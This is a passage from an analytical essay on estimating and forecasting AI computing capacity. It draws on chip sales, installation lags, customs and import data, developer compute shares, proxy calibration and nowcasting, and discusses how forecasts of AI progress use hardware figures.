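If the delivered stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the delay is three months, 80 percent of the stock is in use. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would then have been running at the end of 2025. A six-month delay lowers that to about 13 million. The stock in use grows as fast as the delivered stock as long as the growth rate and the delay stay constant. A shortage of power or buildings would lengthen the delay, and sales would then overstate the growth of usable capacity.

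Retirement matters much less for now. Even if owners had scrapped every accelerator they bought in 2022 and 2023, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been only 8 percent smaller.

### Where official data can act as a check

Customs records can help detect accelerators smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't explicitly count. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It called the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because legal resale through a third country could also produce one, as in the earlier Hong Kong example. Smuggling would change who owns the chips but not the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes them.

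China's official computing total grew far more in the second half of 2025 than Epoch AI's data on chip supply would suggest. The total rose from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS, an increase of about 810,000 H100-equivalents. For the same period, Epoch AI's data show about 264,000 from Huawei and almost none from the H20. Adding Cambricon's sales for the entire year still leaves the supply below 300,000. Operators may have installed chips they had bought earlier, bought from Chinese designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, or used smuggled chips. A different agency reported the December total, which may also explain some of the gap. Neither source is precise enough to show which explanation is right, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any exact figure for China.

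Industry-wide chip sales provide a broader check on Epoch AI's figures. The WSTS forecast for logic chips implied that accelerator revenue would grow by between 78 and 138 percent in 2026. If the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold that year, the average price of an H100-equivalent must fall by between 5 and 29 percent. That is plausible because buyers are moving from Hopper chips to Blackwell chips and TPUs. If Epoch AI's figures had implied that computing was becoming much more expensive, at least one of the two sources would probably be wrong. TSMC's monthly revenue could provide a similar check sooner.

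Physical evidence usefully complements both. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. But the mistaken Trainium2 estimate also started from a study of data centres, and the error came from the researchers' guess about what share of the chips was elsewhere. If EIA's mandatory survey goes ahead, official electricity data by site would reduce the need for such guesses.

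## From hardware statistics to forecasts of AI progress

Several steps lie between a chip sale and a better AI model. A buyer has to install the chip, and an AI developer has to own or rent it and decide what to run on it. How much that work improves a model then depends on the developer's algorithms. For one developer and one use:

effective compute = chips sold × share running × developer's share × share for that use × algorithmic efficiency

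By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 80 percent of them were running, and OpenAI had about 11 percent of those and used about half of its share for research and training, then it had roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents for developing models, before adjusting for better algorithms. These figures are multiplied together, so a 20 percent error in any of them changes the result by 20 percent, and a perfect count of chips sold would remove only the error in the sales figure.

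| Step | Estimate for the end of 2025 | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | About 20 million H100-equivalents | Customs values and investment, in money |
| Running | 12 to 16 million | Electricity sales; in China, a national total |
| Used by five leading developers | About 6 million | None |
| Split between development and serving users | About half each at OpenAI | None |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubling in roughly 8 months | None |
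| Capability | Private benchmarks | None |

The official statistic closest to the end of the chain is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), three Federal Reserve economists, recommend it in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* as an early signal of adoption. But firms can adopt existing models without the best models improving, and the headline figure doesn't show how much each firm uses AI. For capability, the paper uses measurements from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a person, for an AI model to have a 50% chance of completing it.

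The second step is uncertain because nobody has detailed data on installation times. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a lag of about three months between delivery and revenue, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months early that year. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, but warns that a typical lag can mislead when installation times vary. For example, if the delivered stock triples annually, and two-thirds of chips wait a year while the rest start immediately, 56 percent of the stock is running. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give 33 percent.

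### Who uses the chips

The companies that own accelerators are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
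| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians total 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the world's running capacity if that was 16 million and 51 percent if it was 12 million. Other likely users include smaller language-model companies and social media recommendation systems.

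OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI gives that reading only a 10 percent chance. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million for 2025, close to the main estimate. The two methods differ more for 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

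The evidence for the other companies is weaker. The estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in an OpenAI memo to investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference. The share of Meta's chips that serve frontier AI instead of recommendations could be between 33 and 81 percent.

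Official statistics can miss even very large changes in which companies use existing AI hardware. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The site has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal required no new chips, imports or buildings, and the same machines could keep drawing the same power.

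The size of a training run also depends on how a developer divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between development and serving users in 2025, after putting a larger share into development in 2024. Most of the development share in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A developer could therefore double the size of its largest training run by cancelling experiments, without acquiring more chips.

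### Calibrating a proxy

A forecaster who wants to use an official series as a proxy for accelerators first has to estimate how the two are related. The usual method is a regression on past data. In growth rates, it is:

growth in accelerator supply = *a* + *b* × growth in the official series + error

The forecaster estimates *a* and *b* from, say, the quarters up to the end of 2024, then predicts supply in 2025 and compares the predictions with the best estimates of what happened. The official series is useful only if these predictions have smaller errors than those made by extending the trend in supply. If a series records an earlier step in production, the forecaster should use its growth from an earlier quarter to predict supply.

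Comparing growth rates instead of levels can reverse the apparent relationship between two series. In the earlier table comparing the Federal Reserve's semiconductor index with H100-equivalents sold, both rise every year from 2022 to 2025, and the correlation between their logarithms is 0.92. But the index's growth sped up each year, from about 4 to 14 percent, while growth in accelerator sales slowed from more than fourfold to about 2.5-fold. The correlation between the growth rates is close to −1. Three growth rates are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that the high correlation in levels is no evidence that the index can detect a change in how fast AI hardware sales are growing.

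This is a reason to disagree with Soto and colleagues' recommendation to use the same index as a sign that chip supply is expanding to meet AI demand. The index may show this for American plants, but most accelerators come from Taiwan.

Errors in the supply estimates also limit how precise any calibration can be. Epoch AI's median estimate of Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 was 791,000, with a 90 percent interval of 676,000 to 930,000. A proxy that missed the median by 10 percent could still have been exactly right. Epoch AI also derives these numbers from Nvidia's revenue, so a proxy measured in dollars may match them by tracking revenue, even if it tracks the number of chips poorly.

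A relationship that held in the past can break. Warning signs include a run of errors in the same direction and a value of *b* that keeps changing as new quarters are added to the regression. There are so few quarters of data on the AI boom that these signs may appear too late, so a forecaster also needs to know what the proxy contains.

### A ratio that fails when memory prices rise

The rise in memory prices in 2026 is an example of a break that forecasters could have foreseen from what the series includes. In a hypothetical case, a country imports one type of AI server, which contains $10,000 of memory and $40,000 of other hardware and chip costs per accelerator. In 2025, a forecaster finds that dividing the value of imports by $50,000 gives the exact number of accelerators. Memory then triples in price by the third quarter of 2026.

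| Quarter | Accelerators | Memory cost per accelerator | Imports | Estimate from the old ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.0 million | $10,000 | $50.0 billion | 1.00 million | 0% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 million | $10,000 | $55.0 billion | 1.10 million | 0% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.2 million | $15,000 | $66.0 billion | 1.32 million | +10% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.3 million | $25,000 | $84.5 billion | 1.69 million | +30% |
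| Q3 2026 | 1.3 million | $30,000 | $91.0 billion | 1.82 million | +40% |

The ratio was exactly right in both quarters in which the forecaster could test it. But in the last quarter, it implied that accelerator imports were still growing when they had stopped growing.

A price index can correct much of this error. The Bank of Korea publishes export prices for DRAM, and Soto and colleagues use them as a proxy for the cost of AI hardware. If the index shows that prices tripled, the forecaster can raise the assumed value per accelerator from $50,000 to $70,000 and get the correct count of 1.3 million. But large buyers may pay contract prices that rise more slowly than the index. If the server maker's memory costs only doubled, imports would be $78 billion and the same adjustment would give 1.1 million accelerators, which is 14 percent too low.

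Real data showed signs of this problem by the spring. Oxford Economics' *Asia Chip Export Index May 2026* (2026) reports that the value of chip exports from five Asian economies rose 80.7 percent in the year to March, and that the gap between value and volume had reached a record. Forecasters who saw that gap should have stopped relying on any ratio based on dollars.

### Estimates of the current quarter

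Economists call an estimate of the present or very recent past a nowcast. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model nowcasts business investment in equipment. According to DatasetIQ, it combines a bridge-equation approach with other statistical methods. A bridge equation relates a quarterly component of GDP to monthly data that come out sooner. The equipment estimate includes aircraft and vehicles as well as servers, so it can't show how many accelerators companies are installing.

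A model can miss the AI boom if it uses the wrong monthly data. In *How I was wrong in Q1*, the forecaster dbachman describes predicting 5.9 percent growth in equipment investment when the published figure was 17 percent. The model used domestic shipments and left out a surge in imports, which probably included computer chips.

Adding import data doesn't reliably give an early signal either. Econbrowser's *Does Slowing AI-Related Imports Mean Slowing Investment?* finds some evidence, at the 6 percent significance level, that past growth in imports of computers and semiconductors helps predict growth in investment in information equipment and software. But imports in one quarter showed no correlation with investment in the next, so the post concludes that they are not a reliable leading indicator at quarterly frequency. It also notes that monthly imports had, for the time being, peaked in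 April 2026. Imports of these goods then rose sharply in July, which cast doubt on reading the April peak as the start of a slowdown.

Combining several series can also introduce error. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) warns against simply adding inflation-adjusted series when their relative prices have changed. Import prices for computers and peripherals had risen about 15 percent faster than software prices over the previous year.

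Some analysts use Taiwan's exports to predict Nvidia's revenue. Saleem reports in *UBS* that the Swiss bank used them to estimate Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $42 billion for the quarter ending in April 2025. Nvidia later reported $39.1 billion, so the estimate was 7 percent too high. The company said that new export rules had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20 chips, which would account for most of the error. Nvidia's own guidance, which was for total revenue, was closer. It forecast $43 billion, within 3 percent of the $44.1 billion it reported.

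The relationship has been unstable since then. A broker's note quoted in Finviz's *Taiwan Export Data Signals Potential Upside for Nvidia (NVDA)* put Taiwan's computer exports excluding laptops at $66.2 billion from November 2025 to January 2026, 25 percent more than in the previous three months. The broker expected Nvidia's data-centre revenue to grow by about 18 percent and treated the exports as a sign that growth might be higher, but acknowledged that the two had "decoupled" in recent periods. Nvidia's total revenue grew by about 19 percent, much closer to the broker's forecast for data-centre revenue than to the growth in exports.

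Taiwan's company data may be more useful than its export totals. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* argues that the monthly sales figures listed companies must publish are the best leading indicator of global demand. Their main advantage is detail, since an analyst can follow a server maker and a cooling supplier separately, but prices still affect the figures.

Project records can extend forecasts further ahead. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) start from planned American data centres, estimate how many their owners will abandon, and apply the typical times from planning to the start of construction and from there to completion. In December 2025 they predicted that investment would reach an annual rate of $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. This prediction is hard to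 test cleanly because BEA publishes no single figure for data-centre investment.

One way to estimate such a total is to assume that ordinary computer investment kept to its pre-2023 trend and attribute the rest to AI. This method gets less reliable each year. In early 2026, annualized investment in computers was about $237 billion above its 2023 total of $149 billion. That whole increase counts as AI investment if ordinary investment stayed flat, but only about $195 billion of it does if ordinary investment grew by 10 percent a year.

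### The cost of delay

A hardware figure describes the middle of the period it covers, on average, so it is already old when it comes out. US customs data are about seven weeks old on release, and the first estimate of quarterly investment is about two and a half months old. If capacity doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *m* months old understates the present by:

shortfall = 1 − 2^(−*m*/*d*)

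| Age of the figure | Capacity doubles every 7 months | Capacity doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 7% |
| 2 months | 18% | 14% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% |

Seven months matches Epoch AI's earlier growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, and nine months matches its October 2026 estimate for quarterly additions.

Forecasters can avoid most of this error by extending the trend to the present. If they assume a doubling time of nine months when the true one is seven, their estimate will be only 4 percent too low with a two-month-old figure and 12 percent too low with a six-month-old one. Quickly published data are therefore most valuable when growth changes suddenly, for example because of an export ban or a power shortage. When growth is steady, an accurate figure from six months ago can be better than a noisy one from last month.

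Algorithmic progress is much more uncertain than hardware growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over six months, that interval implies algorithmic efficiency between 20 percent below and 37 percent above the central estimate. Over two years, it implies gains of 3-fold to 28-fold, while Epoch AI's two growth rates for hardware imply a narrower range of 6-fold to 11-fold.

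The algorithmic estimate also relies on models released up to 2023, and its single rate may not apply to all models. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the historical gain came from innovations that help large models far more than small ones. If so, algorithmic progress depends partly on how fast computing grows, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent will misjudge both.

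### How forecasts of AI progress use compute

Forecasts of AI progress mostly take their hardware figures from company disclosures and supply-chain research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* modelled bottlenecks in chip production and predicted that the world's stock of AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It also predicted that the two or three largest users would each reach 15 to 20 percent of that capacity.

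*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and calls this growth a major driver of better capabilities. Forecasters who extend that trend need to know whether developers can keep getting enough chips.

Researchers have begun to use official statistics in this work, mainly as evidence of where chips go. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database launched in October 2026 that uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate each country's share of AI computing capacity. It finds that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. This is a sensible use of customs data, because a price rise that affects every importer equally changes the total but not the shares.

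Soto and colleagues go further and track construction, investment and chip production alongside METR's results. They use the series to monitor the buildout and its economic effects, but don't estimate how much an extra dollar of investment improves capability.

### Whether hardware or its use matters more

One view is that, of the inputs to AI progress, hardware is the easiest to forecast. Chips take months to make and data centres take longer to build, so much of next year's supply is already visible in orders and construction. The record so far supports this. On *AI 2027*'s growth path, the stock of AI compute would have reached about 18.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 8 percent below Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. Forecasts of algorithmic progress cannot be checked as precisely, because researchers disagree even about past progress.

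Hardware is much harder to forecast when it depends on projects that nobody has planned yet. Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that US data-centre investment in 2027 will be $360 billion if new plans arrive at a quarter of the average pace of 2024 and 2025, and $930 billion if they arrive at twice that pace.

The opposing view is that allocation and algorithms now matter more than the total supply of chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the global stock of chips sold grew about 2.9-fold. A forecaster who assumed OpenAI's capacity would grow at the global rate would have predicted 1.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.7 million. That error is far larger than the one in *AI 2027*'s forecast of the global total.

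This view is more convincing for forecasts of a year or two. A developer can grow faster than the industry by renting chips that others were using, and the uncertainty about algorithms is larger than the uncertainty about supply. But a developer can't increase its share forever. In a scenario from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five.

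At that point their growth would depend much more directly on the production of new chips. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. Investment and customs data should show whether spending is growing that fast, despite the problems with prices and classifications. Towards the end of the decade, the official series may therefore become more useful for forecasting AI capabilities than they are in 2026.
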